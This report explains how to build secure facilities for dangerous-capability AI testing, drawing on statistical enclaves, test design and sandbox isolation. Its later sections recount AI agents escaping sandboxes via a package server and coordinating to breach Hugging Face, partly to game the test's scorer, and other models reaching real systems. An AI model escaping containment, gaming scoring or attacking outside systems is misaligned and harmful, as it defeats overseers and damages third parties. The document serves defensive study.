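# Secure facilities for AI evaluations that produce hazardous outputs

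## Why some AI tests produce dangerous material

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can do something that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into a computer network or helping someone make a biological weapon. AI companies run these tests before they release a new model, and government institutes and outside specialists run their own. When a model does well, the test often produces hazardous output, such as a program that breaks into other software or usable instructions for growing a virus. The term covers anything from a test that could cause harm or break the law if it left the facility, or that is harmful or illegal merely by existing. The testers have to store and read this material, then decide how much of it anyone else may see.

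Statistical offices have faced a related problem for decades, because researchers want to study the tax, health and school records they hold, which the public supplied in confidence. Many offices now run an enclave, a controlled environment where approved researchers analyse confidential data without taking it away. A facility that tests AI could borrow some of the enclaves' established routines for admitting people, supervising their work and checking what leaves.

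### What the tests measure

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes dangerous-capability evaluations, which measure what an advanced model can do, from alignment evaluations, which measure whether it is inclined to use its abilities harmfully. The paper lists nine dangerous capabilities, including cyber-offence, weapons acquisition, political strategy and long-range planning. Tests of these capabilities differ greatly in how much hazardous output they produce. A planning test produces little that needs to be secured, but a model that passes a hard cyber-offence test has usually written a working attack.

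In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 primer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, Carter Musheno calls a capability dangerous when it materially weakens some constraint on a credible path to harm. Testers therefore have to determine what the model adds to the tools a given person already has. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for such tests, likewise starts with a threat model, a description of the adversary the model might help. Musheno cites a study in which non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. Yet a laboratory trial with 153 participants, using models from mid-2025, found no significant effect on whether people completed the lab work. Newer models may do better, but someone with a written protocol still has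 to carry it out in a lab to produce a virus.

*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes four testing techniques. The one that takes the fewest resources is a set of questions, with a second AI model marking the answers against a rubric that experts wrote. Agent evaluations give the model tools and a longer task, often a "capture the flag" exercise in which it must find a hidden marker inside a target computer system. In expert red teaming, specialists probe the model by hand. Uplift studies compare people who have the model's help with people who have ordinary tools such as internet search.

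The dangerous material a test produces depends on the technique. A virology question set comes with a grading rubric, which may be more accurate than anything the model writes. A capture-the-flag run produces attack code, and an uplift study can produce protocols that volunteers wrote. The institute wants uplift studies to use tasks that are not actually harmful, which limits the dangerous material they produce.

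### Why testers switch the safeguards off

Developers train publicly released models to refuse dangerous requests, and use separate programs, called classifiers, to monitor conversations and block some of the dangerous content that gets through. Testing a model with these safeguards in place mostly measures the safeguards. If the model refuses to write an exploit, the tester does not know whether it could have written one, and an attacker who gets around the refusal will be able to use whatever ability the model has.

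The AI Security Institute asks developers for a "helpful-only" version of each model, one without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. It also wants to be able to turn the other safeguards on and off, and to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a narrow task. The institute aims to get close to the most that a motivated attacker could extract, but admits that it is a long way from being able to claim it has reached that limit.

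Companies test models in much the same way. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 models, a helpful-only version without any safeguards exists during training, and the company has outside evaluators test versions with harmlessness training, without it, or both. Anthropic concluded that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. Refusals alone can't support that finding, so some of the records behind it probably contain that help, or part of it.

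### What a test leaves behind

A test run leaves behind a transcript, which is the full record of what the model wrote and did, along with the files it created and its scores. The transcript is the largest of these. Most scores look harmless, but Shevlane and colleagues put results first among the four kinds of hazardous information they think evaluations could spread, because evidence of a new offensive technology could draw money into weapons programmes. The other three are the test datasets, which someone else could use to train a model; the prompts and training methods used to elicit a dangerous capability; and any model that the testers deliberately made dangerous.

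Fine-tuning can turn a fairly safe model into one that is better at the harmful task than anything the public can use, and the resulting model is a file that somebody can copy. The AI Security Institute accepts that its own work might produce systems riskier than the ones it received. When the method would itself count as a research contribution, Shevlane and colleagues compare the work to gain-of-function research in virology, in which scientists give a pathogen new abilities to study it. They suggest that such work may need very high security.

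Testers cannot always predict what dangerous material a test will produce. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test of the Astra model's skill with 20 serious, publicly known flaws in V8, the software that runs web-page code inside Google's Chrome browser. During the test, Astra also found and used two flaws that were not public, and OpenAI had to begin disclosing them to V8's maintainers.

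### Three ways of doing harm

An exploit is a program that takes advantage of a flaw in other software. It takes effect when a computer runs it, even if no one understands it. A trusted analyst can read an exploit fairly safely on a machine that cannot execute it, but running it on a machine that can reach the internet is riskier.

A protocol for growing or altering a pathogen causes harm only if someone understands it and follows it in a laboratory with the right materials. Disconnecting the computer from the network gives only limited protection, because a reader may remember the important steps after leaving the building.

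Making or possessing sexual abuse imagery of children is a crime in many countries, so an offence can occur even if nothing leaves the facility. A tester who asks an image model for such pictures to see whether it will comply might commit this crime, even though the test is meant to help prevent it.

In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) defined an information hazard as a risk that comes from spreading true information, or from the chance that it will spread, where the information may do harm or enable someone to do it. Among the forms he described is the data hazard, which lies in specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard needs no details, because a capable developer who learns that something is possible may be able to work out the rest. An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to an especially potent option, even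 if the option is already public knowledge.

In AI testing, a sound pathogen protocol is a data hazard. A test's main result can be an idea hazard, and a report that ranks the attacks a model handled best can be an attention hazard, even if all of them are in textbooks.

Bostrom's concept of an information hazard does not fit these outputs perfectly. A generated picture is not true information about anything, and the law on abuse imagery applies even if the picture never spreads. Bostrom also set aside false information, which complicates testing because models make mistakes. A protocol that would fail in the laboratory is not an information hazard in his sense, but only an expert may be able to distinguish it from one that would work. A cautious facility therefore has to guard both until an expert has checked them.

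Bostrom thought that the best response to an information hazard is often to carry on as if it did not exist, and that a clumsy attempt at suppression may tell an adversary where to look. He added that outsiders often have reason to be sceptical when insiders insist on keeping their dealings private. This applies to AI companies, because a developer that keeps everything from its tests secret also withholds the evidence others would need to judge its safety claims.

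### The enclave and the Five Safes

Enclaves grew out of the same conflict between use and secrecy. *Five Safes*, by Desai, Ritchie and Welpton, describes a dilemma for public bodies, whose data are worth most to society when many researchers can use them but come from people who expect confidentiality. An enclave lets researchers work with the data where they are held. Enclaves are also commonly called trusted research environments or secure data environments, according to *Trusted research environments*, a guide from ADR UK, a partnership that opens government records to research.

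The Secure Research Service of the UK's Office for National Statistics is a large working example, with 868 current projects in July 2026. ADR UK's *Office for National Statistics (ONS)* (2025) reported over 6,000 accredited researchers and 142 datasets.

The service follows the Five Safes, a framework created in 2003 as a simple way to describe an earlier ONS laboratory. It splits the difficult decision about access into separate questions about projects, people, data, settings and outputs. Desai and colleagues stress that "safe" is a measure and not a state. Under "safe data", for example, an agency judges how risky its data are, and they may be very risky.

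Under "safe projects", the agency asks whether the proposed use is appropriate. Someone who wants to study ONS records submits a plan, which goes through a feasibility check, an ethics assessment and approval by the data's owner before the UK Statistics Authority accredits it. The ONS reports that the median time from application to approval was 50 working days in the year to September 2026, including the time researchers spent on their part.

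"Safe people" is about whether the agency can trust the researchers. ONS trains and accredits them before they see any data. Desai and colleagues report that most breaches by academics are mistakes, and that most of the rest come from people who ignore rules they find inconvenient. Researchers worry more about losing access to data than about threats of prosecution. Many data professionals consider seniority a very poor guide to who will follow the rules.

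The third heading, safe data, covers the risk that someone could recognise a person in the records. ONS de-identifies its data before researchers can use them, but removing names is often not enough. A 109-year-old man in Brussels, for example, could probably be identified from his age and city alone. One common measure of the remaining risk is *k*-anonymity. A dataset has it if, for a chosen set of characteristics such as age, sex and district, every combination that occurs is shared by at least *k* records. An intruder who knows those characteristics then has at most a 1 in *k* chance of picking the right record. Raising *k* from 3 to 10 makes the data safer but less detailed.

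A safe setting is one where the place and the technology limit unauthorised use. Office for National Statistics (ONS) projects with the strictest access rules run only in a safe room or in a SafePod, a small secure room usually found at a university. If even one dataset in a project requires this, the whole project must run there, even if the researcher's employer has approval for home working. The ONS forbids access from outside the UK and allows researchers to use a mobile phone only to receive a login code.

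Safe outputs concerns what leaves the facility. In a step called output checking, staff apply statistical disclosure control, the methods that stop published statistics from revealing facts about an identifiable person or firm. The Department for Education's *Statistical Disclosure Control Policy for DfE data* (2026) bars the release of pupil counts below 10 by default, although it usually allows zeros. Researchers must recalculate any total in a table without the hidden numbers, or a reader could recover them by subtraction. They may ask for an exception if they can show that a smaller count is safe and vital to the work. Under HDR UK's *SAFE Outputs*, guidance for health-data enclaves, approved files leave through a single controlled route called an airlock, and there must be an appeals process for decisions about release.

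An agency can answer each question separately, but it has to judge the five answers together. A file that anyone can download relies almost entirely on safe data, while an enclave can keep the data detailed because its other controls are strong.

### Where the two facilities differ

A test facility could already use the same five headings, since it also has to decide which projects are worth the risk and whom to let in. The difficulties in applying them come from the hazardous material the tests produce.

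| | Statistical enclave | AI test facility |
|---|---|---|
| Where the secret comes from | Someone brings it in | The test creates it |
| Effect of pooling | Risk often falls | One item can be hazardous alone |
| Behaviour of the material | Passive | A tested agent may act |
| Whom a leak could harm | People and firms in the data | Possibly anyone |

An enclave's staff know much about their secrets in advance. At ONS, for example, a catalogue lists the access conditions for every dataset before a researcher applies for it. The two flaws that Astra found could not have been listed beforehand. A test facility therefore has to classify much of its material after a test has produced it, and until then it is prudent to treat all of it as the worst the test could have produced.

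Pooling data helps protect the people it describes. Preen, Albashir and colleagues (2022), in *A Multi-Language Toolkit for the Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs*, explain that a minimum count leaves enough uncertainty about any single person behind a statistic. This protection can fail if one large firm accounts for most of an industry's sales, because the industry total then nearly reveals the firm's own figure. A threshold of 10 is still useful for most tables, but hazardous output has no equivalent threshold, because one working exploit is just as dangerous in a file with five hundred harmless answers. Scores are at least partly an exception, since an average over hundreds of tasks reveals little about how the model did any one of them.

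The last difference, which may be the hardest to design around, is that a model under test can try to escape. Enclave controls restrain human researchers, most of whom mean well, and the data inside can't act on its own. A model in a cyber test has attack skills and may turn them on its surroundings. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models under test had escaped isolation and broken into another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI later built decoy targets around very hard tasks to see whether models would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing the work. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, tried to reach the decoys in 56% of tests, while the newer Astra never did. Despite this large improvement, a facility has to be ready for the next model before it knows which of the two that model will resemble. Enclaves offer little guidance here. The ONS doesn't let anyone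 bring machine-learning model files in or take them out, but a laboratory that tests models has to bring them in.

Research data custodians have also had failures, including the breach at UK Biobank, which holds health data on half a million British volunteers. Their methods are a starting point with a known record, good and bad. Anyone building a test facility would need to determine which of those methods still work when the secrets are new, a single item can be enough to do harm, and the AI system under study can act.

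## Designing tests that produce less hazardous material

Test design is a facility's first control, because the facility doesn't have to guard material that the test never produces. Before running a model, the designers decide what it must produce, and they can leave out anything the measurement doesn't need.

Enclaves work on the same principle. Data protection law in the UK and the EU limits personal data to what is necessary for a stated purpose, so an enclave gives each project only the fields it needs. A researcher comparing wages between regions gets each worker's region but not their address. A test designer can likewise check which conclusion depends on each planned output. Testing whether a model can spot the mistake in a virology procedure, for example, does not require the model to write the corrected version.

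Restricting what a test produces can lose more useful information than withholding data in an enclave, because enclave staff know which fields they are withholding, whereas a test is partly a search for abilities that nobody expected. OpenAI would not have learned that Astra could find new flaws in a browser if the model had only chosen between listed answers.

### Knowledge questions

The least hazardous tests ask a model to pick an answer. A well-known early example is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a 2024 set of multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and computer security. *FUSE* groups it with other question sets that measure only whether a model knows dangerous information.

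Many later evaluations require longer answers. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each, on which specialists with PhDs or similar experience scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. OpenAI made a multiple-choice test about laboratory protocols open-ended so that it would be harder and more realistic, according to *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting such tests (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025). Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5.1 long tasks in which it had to plan the acquisition of a pathogen from start to finish. Changes like these make a test more informative, but they also produce more text to protect.

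Evaluators still use multiple choice, but in harder forms. Anthropic still uses the Virology Capabilities Test, whose questions include images. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) scored models on questions that required marking every true statement in a list of four to ten. Random marking gets a list of four right one time in 16 and a list of ten right one time in 1,024, compared with one time in four for an ordinary four-option question. A designer can therefore make guessing much harder without having the model write any more text.

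Such questions do not show whether a model could produce the steps of a procedure unprompted, or adapt them to the equipment someone has. *FUSE* measured 12 commercial models on their knowledge, their resistance to manipulation and how usable their harmful answers were. The correlations between these measures were only 0.33 to 0.56, so a knowledge score weakly predicts the other two.

Multiple-choice tests still carry some hazard. The answer key may be sensitive, and a model that reasons at length before choosing an answer may write out much of a hazardous procedure. If the facility needs only the chosen letter, it can discard the reasoning.

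### Harmless stand-ins

A proxy task involves the same kind of work as a hazardous task but replaces the dangerous organism or chemical with a harmless one. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the laboratory trial that used proxy tasks with 153 novices. Participants grew human cells, assembled DNA and tried to make adeno-associated virus (AAV), which gene therapies use to deliver DNA.

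Active Site, the organisation behind the trial, explains in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that AAV is naturally unable to replicate by itself, which makes it safer to study. Biologists generally consider it simpler to build than influenza, so a novice who succeeds with AAV might still fail with influenza. The trial's records describe ordinary laboratory work, but some of the skills carry over to dangerous viruses, as they must for the task to be a useful proxy.

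Some proxy tests produce almost no hazardous output that needs to be stored. Anthropic gives models 1,000 unpublished variants of AAV's outer shell and asks for the probability that each will assemble correctly. The model returns a list of numbers, which a program compares with laboratory measurements. Anthropic calls the result a "necessary but insufficient" early indicator of skill at predicting how new viral shells behave. Assembly is only the first of many properties that someone designing a virus would have to get right.

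Designers can also replace an attack with a defensive problem. In another of Anthropic's exercises, biologists used the model to plan how a crop could resist a hypothetical engineered fungus. For the newer Mythos 5.2, participants worked on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and on rare-earth elements, according to system card extracts quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026). These topics appear to stand in for biological and chemical weapons work.

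Another advantage of harmless tasks is that models seldom refuse them. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026), a set of biology tasks for AI agents, asked eight models to write code for a laboratory robot that joins pieces of DNA. Only one model refused any attempts. Three refused every attempt at another task, getting past the checks that DNA sellers run on orders, even though the researchers had disguised its purpose. A facility may therefore be able to run a harmless proxy on an ordinary model, without asking the developer for a helpful-only version.

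However, the more closely a stand-in resembles the real pathogen or chemical, the better the test predicts a model's dangerous abilities, and the more of the model's answer an attacker could reuse.

### Software built to be attacked

For a cyber test, designers can write a program with a deliberate flaw and ask the model to break into it. The exploit works only on that program, which nobody outside the facility runs. The transcript may still contain techniques that would work elsewhere, and the model may find a genuine flaw in the operating system the program runs on.

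The test is less realistic, because planted flaws are often tidier than accidental ones and a small program is easier to search than a browser. Testers can compromise by using an old version of a real product whose flaws the maker has since fixed. An exploit for that version would still work on any computer that has not been updated, so the facility has to handle it as hazardous.

In a capture-the-flag test, the hidden marker can be a random string, and a scoring program checks whether the model submits it. Scoring doesn't require keeping the exploit, so the facility can wipe the target and the attack code together. Changing the string for each run stops a model from repeating one it saw in training.

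The captured string shows that the model got in, but not how. A model that found the string through a mistake in the test's set-up gets the same score as one that defeated the program's defences. To tell the two cases apart, testers have to inspect the transcript before they delete it.

### Grading, then deleting

If a test requires free-text answers, the facility can have a second model grade each answer, then record the score and delete the answer. The UK AI Security Institute already has models grade laboratory protocols on a 10-point scale, where any score below five means that at least one essential component is missing. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial of written plans for reconstructing a virus, which used a rubric of 14 elements that a workable protocol should contain. A record of how many elements were present is much less useful to an attacker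 than the protocol, although the rubric itself needs protection.

If a facility deletes a model's answers after grading them, it can't correct grading errors later. When *FUSE* compared its automatic grader with three experts, the grader rated harmful answers an average of 18 points higher on a 100-point scale. It ranked the answers in roughly the same order as the experts did (a rank correlation of 0.63), so the framework uses it to rank models and not to measure absolute risk. A facility that had kept only those scores would have overstated the danger and had no text to regrade.

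Liu and colleagues prefer that a program check the finished product against fixed criteria, because the result is reproducible. The criteria can still be wrong, however. Anthropic found that automatic scoring in a DNA-screening test could reject approaches that might work and pass designs that would not produce a functioning virus. It plans to drop the test because it doubts that the scores are a meaningful proxy for whether the designs would work.

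A sensible compromise is for experts to grade a random sample of the outputs before the facility deletes them, so that they can estimate the automatic grader's error and correct the remaining scores. McCaslin and colleagues want developers to report whether they compared automatic graders with human ones, and developers can't begin that comparison after the outputs are deleted.

### Stopping once the model has shown the ability

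Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, conclude that tests can set a lower bound on a model's ability but not an upper one. A failed run may only mean that the testers didn't bring the ability out. A successful run shows that the model has it, so if the only question is whether a model can do something at all, testers can stop at the first success.

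Stopping a test at the first success can greatly reduce the hazardous material it produces. The UK AI Security Institute normally repeats each task 10 times per model. A model that succeeds 80% of the time would produce about eight working answers in 10 runs, but only one if testers stopped at the first. But stopping early gives a poor estimate of the model's reliability. A model that succeeds half the time has a 50% chance of passing on its first run, and would then look the same as a model that never fails.

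Failures give no similar reason to stop, because after 10 failures in a row the true success rate could still be as high as 26% at the usual 95% confidence level. In June 2026, METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do on their own, gave Claude Mythos 5 a minimal set of 38 hard software tasks to get a quick upper bound on its ability (METR, 2026). The model solved some tasks that no public model evaluated by METR had solved before, and METR could not set the bound without developing more hard tasks.

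Testers could also stop a run before the model finishes anything usable, but this could overstate how much the model helps. In a trial by Hong and colleagues, novices with AI models got further than the internet-only group at 21 of 22 monitored steps, yet were no more likely to complete the whole sequence. If the trial had ended at an intermediate step, it might have shown a clear benefit.

Testers should set their stopping rule before the first run, or they may be tempted to stop when the result suits them. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to state which results would rule a capability in or out, and a stopping rule could use those results as its thresholds.

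### How well proxies predict practical ability

Critics of proxies can point to errors in both directions. Hong and colleagues chose AI models that did well on biology benchmarks, but only 5.2% of the novices who used them completed the core laboratory sequence, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet. However, Zhang and colleagues found that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based tasks as novices without them. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) compares the two results and suggests that models may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching.

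The two studies used different people and tasks, so the gap between them is only a rough measure of how far proxies overstate ability. The laboratory trial's designers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to finish, but so few did that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. A pooled analysis of all the tasks estimated that models raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Earlier laboratory evidence is even more limited. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists trials with just 8 and 10 participants.

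Proxy tests can also understate a model's ability. Liu and colleagues took their robot task into a laboratory, where an OpenAI model's code assembled harmless DNA correctly in all three attempts, a better record than in simulation. They suspect this was because a person ran the code and passed error messages back until it worked, whereas in simulation the model did not always check its own code. Barnett and Thiergart cite a larger change in a cyber test, where GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of a set of software flaws, then 71% on a single attempt after other researchers gave it better tools and instructions.

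Defenders of proxies can reply that a facility should reserve full tests for cases that proxies can no longer settle. Developers already do some of this. Anthropic may skip expensive human trials for a model that doesn't advance the frontier, because the trials are unlikely to change its risk assessment. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on the two long virology tasks, above the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable, so those scores could not rule out serious ability. Anthropic also relied on expert testing. The UK AI Security Institute checks only selected protocols in a laboratory.

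This is a good reply when proxies overstate ability, because a false alarm leads to a fuller test. It is weaker when proxies understate ability, because a dangerous model may fail the proxy and never reach the next stage. Mowshowitz doubts that exercises like the bacteriophage one will give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. A facility could guard against missing a dangerous model by occasionally giving the full test to a model that failed the proxy.

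Full tests need not involve a dangerous pathogen, either. The AAV trial tested how people worked with a harmless virus in a real laboratory. Reflection acknowledges that its own trial, which used written plans, could not measure laboratory skill or show whether the protocols would work.

### One question in three forms

A facility could test in three ways whether a model could help a novice whose attempt to grow a dangerous virus has failed.

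| Form | What the model produces | What is left to store | What the score leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | The most likely cause, from five options | The question, its key and a letter | Whether the model could find the cause without the list |
| Proxy task | Advice on a similar failure with AAV | Ordinary laboratory advice and a score | Whether the advice would work for the dangerous virus |
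| Free text | A corrected procedure for the dangerous virus | The transcript, the rubric and a score | Whether a novice could carry out the procedure |

The facility would normally begin with many multiple-choice questions of this kind. A model that often fails to recognise the right cause in a list is unlikely to find it unaided, though testers should try better instructions before drawing that conclusion. If the model does well, testers can use the proxy task to check whether it can give useful advice to someone working in a lab.

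Free-text answers are worth their risk only if the model passes the proxy test and a decision still depends on what it knows about the dangerous virus. Even then, the facility can set the number of runs in advance, have experts check a sample of the grades and delete the answers. The scores, the rubric and any answers the experts have not finished reading would remain, and all of them need secure storage.

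## Isolating the machines that run exploit code

Testers cannot answer every question about a model's attack skills with harmless stand-ins. To learn whether a model can break into a realistic network, they have to let it run attack code, usually in an isolated computing environment called a sandbox. The sandbox has to contain both the exploit and the model that wrote it.

### The layers of a sandbox

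A language model only produces text. To run a program, it writes a command, and separate software executes the command and sends back the result. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) publishes free software for this, called Inspect. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* explains that Inspect stays outside the sandbox and passes in the model's commands. The model also runs outside the sandbox, so an agent that takes over the sandbox does not automatically get the files that make up the model. AISI acknowledges that a future agent might attack Inspect itself from inside the sandbox.

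The toolkit distinguishes three kinds of isolation: tooling, host and network. Tooling isolation limits which tools the model may call and whether it can run code. Knowledge questions need no tools, but a cyber test needs at least a command line. A capable model can use the command line to write most of the tools it lacks, so a short list of permitted tools gives little protection.

Host isolation protects the computer on which the sandbox runs. A container, the lighter barrier, gives a program its own files and settings but shares the host's kernel, the core of its operating system, so a flaw in the kernel can let the program out. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer with its own kernel, so an agent that takes full control of it still has to defeat the software that imitates the computer. Virtual machines use more memory and start more slowly than containers, which matters when a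 test launches thousands of agents.

AISI's toolkit offers containers for ordinary tests and virtual machines for high-risk ones. Testers can also combine the two, as AISI did for SandboxEscapeBench, which tests whether agents can break out of containers. Each container runs inside a hardened virtual machine, so an agent that escapes the container is still cut off from real infrastructure.

Network isolation controls which other machines the sandbox can reach. Much of this involves restricting egress, which is any traffic or file leaving the environment. An agent that has taken over its host can do damage inside the facility, but it can't attack outsiders without a route to them.

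When AISI released the toolkit, it was mainly concerned that agents might damage infrastructure by accident. It was still researching defences against models that attack their sandboxes on purpose.

### What an enclave's isolation was built to stop

Statistical enclaves also isolate their computers, but mainly to stop people from copying confidential data. Few of their accredited researchers know how to attack a server, and fewer would risk their careers to try. An enclave can therefore rely on technical barriers that a skilled attacker might defeat.

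The risk of losing a career does not deter an agent under test. Testers may have chosen it because it is good at finding flaws, and they may run thousands of copies at once, each trying something different.

This changes how a facility should judge an allowlist, the list of addresses that a computer may contact. According to GitLab (2026), which sells software-development tools, organisations built most allowlists to stop data from leaving. An administrator with that aim checks whether someone could send stolen data to a listed address. With an agent inside, the administrator also has to check whether the software at that address has a flaw the agent could use to go further.

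Agents can also learn a lot from their environment. AISI tested this by asking an agent to explore a sandbox with almost no network access beyond internal connections to language models. The agent found AISI's name in network settings and security certificates, inferred the operator's full name and worked out part of the institute's cloud set-up in detail. Such details are harmless in an enclave, whose users already know where they are, but a test facility should remove them because they could help an agent plan an attack.

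Locked rooms and named user accounts are useful in a test facility because staff could copy an exploit, just as a researcher could copy a medical record, but these measures do not contain the agent.

### How OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, began in July 2026 while OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit software flaws. The models being tested included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. Both ran with reduced safeguards.

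The sandboxes had no direct internet access, according to OpenAI (2026). But agents sometimes need to install software, so the company let them use an internal server that stored software packages and fetched new ones from the internet. The agents found and exploited a previously unknown flaw in this server.

OpenAI had several warnings. Its technical report on the incident describes agents in training runs leaving each other messages on the package server in May. By 26 May, some agents had used the server to reach the internet, and an internal team noticed disallowed access around that time. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run. On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

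Late on 4 July, the agents' activity made the package server unavailable. OpenAI found that agents had gained administrator control of the server. It rebuilt the server, blocked the routes it knew about and resumed cyber tests on 7 July. Early the next day, agents reached the internet through the rebuilt server. Musheno, writing for CSIS, criticises OpenAI for patching the immediate flaws and continuing the tests.

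Two employees of METR and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), estimates that about 1,200 agents sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had been given impossible tasks by mistake and were looking for a way to cheat.

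In its first disclosure, OpenAI said that the agents had gone to Hugging Face for the test's solutions, but Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring program worked so that they could fool it. The investigators saw over a thousand unredacted transcripts, but their inquiry did not cover the earlier training incidents or OpenAI's response.

Between 10 and 13 July, the agents used login credentials that people had left exposed online and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run code on 41 of the live workers that process datasets for its site. They obtained some internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used accounts on four other services, one to relay traffic, one to store data and two only to read from.

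Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself. When it disclosed the attack on 16 July, it knew that an AI agent was responsible but not which model, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data.

On 19 July, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI. Investigators then found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere, and on 20 July Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. OpenAI connected its own test to the attack a week after the attack ended, and announced the connection on 21 July.

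Agents based on another internal model set off the alert on 19 July. They had found material that earlier agents had left on the package server, used it to regain administrator control, and then reached part of OpenAI's cloud systems. Wiping the server completely between runs would have removed that material.

### The error at Irregular

In some tests run by Irregular, a company that tests models for several AI developers, the models could get online without breaking through a barrier. Dan Lahav, its chief executive, said in November 2026 that Irregular had not configured the isolation controls for those tests, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026). He cited time pressure and said that the company had corrected the problem the same day. Irregular's evaluations typically involve thousands of simulations over 48 to 72 hours.

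A second mistake made the open connection more dangerous. The fictional company in one exercise had the same name as a real internet domain, so models trying to attack the fictional company sometimes attacked a real one. Four developers have reported models reaching real systems in these tests.

| Developer | When | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One case in January 2026, three later | In one case, reached a live database with hundreds of rows; in another, published a malicious package that 15 real systems ran |
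| Google | May 2026 | Reached systems at three companies |
| Meta | Early July 2026 | Exploited a flaw, read information and changed a website's database |
| OpenAI | Disclosed in August 2026 | Exploited a real website |

Several of these cases were discovered only because of the Hugging Face attack. After OpenAI disclosed it, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 past test runs and found three incidents, or about one in every 47,000 runs. A random sample of 1,000 of those runs would have had about a 2% chance of including any of the three. Anthropic added the January case in September. OpenAI learned of its own case from Irregular on 29 July.

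Anthropic also judged that its models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. A better-behaved model might have stopped when there were signs that the target was real, but the facility's safety should not have depended on the model's behavior.

### Blocking routes out

A facility has to have a strong sandbox and also check that its controls are on. Such a check would not have stopped the agents at OpenAI. Irregular's controls were off, so a stronger sandbox would not have helped there.

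The safest starting point is to block all outbound connections and then permit only those a test needs. Two separate layers should enforce the block. OpenAI now requires high-risk code to run in virtual machines, with one set of network controls at the sandbox and another in the surrounding computer cluster. It is also adding controls to stop code inside a sandbox from changing the sandbox's network boundary.

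A second layer of isolation helps most when it fails for different reasons from the first. If each layer failed in one run out of 1,000 and the failures were unrelated, both would fail in one run out of a million. If both depended on the same administrator account, a single stolen password could compromise both.

A shared service can defeat both layers, as happened in the July incident. On 9 July, an agent that had taken control of the virtual machine around its sandbox tried to reach the internet, and OpenAI's outbound controls blocked it. The agent then got around those controls through the package server. OpenAI concluded that removing direct internet access is not enough if a sandbox can reach shared services, cloud systems or private network links that lead outside.

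A facility can avoid this weakness by copying the software a test needs before the test begins. The copies can sit on a server with no outside connection, and each run can have its own read-only set so that agents can't leave messages for each other. But testers often can't predict what an agent will need, as AISI notes in its toolkit. A missing package may make a solvable task impossible, and impossible tasks led many of OpenAI's agents to look for ways to cheat.

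OpenAI removed the package server from its research environment after the attack. By October it had moved further towards offline testing, according to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*.

### Limiting what an escaped agent can use

An agent that gets through one barrier will often look for passwords and access tokens to help it through the next. Many of OpenAI's sandboxes shared one credential for the package server, and agents later obtained access tokens valid for a year. If each run has its own credential that expires when the run ends, a stolen one soon becomes useless, and staff can tell which run it came from.

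Test machines should have their own network, cloud accounts and administrators, separate from those the organisation uses for everything else, because an agent with an administrator's credentials can act wherever those credentials work. The strongest separation is an air gap, in which the test machines have no physical connection to the internet or to other IT systems.

In *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack*, Alspach (2026) reports that Harpreet Sidhu, who leads cybersecurity at the consultancy Accenture, argued after the Hugging Face attack that air gaps are no longer optional for such tests. A developer could build an air gap around its own model, but would have to dedicate expensive hardware to it. An outside tester who uses the model over the internet can't, unless the developer hands over the model's files or lets the tester work on its premises.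 The tester can still seal off the sandbox and leave open only the connection between the model and the testing software.

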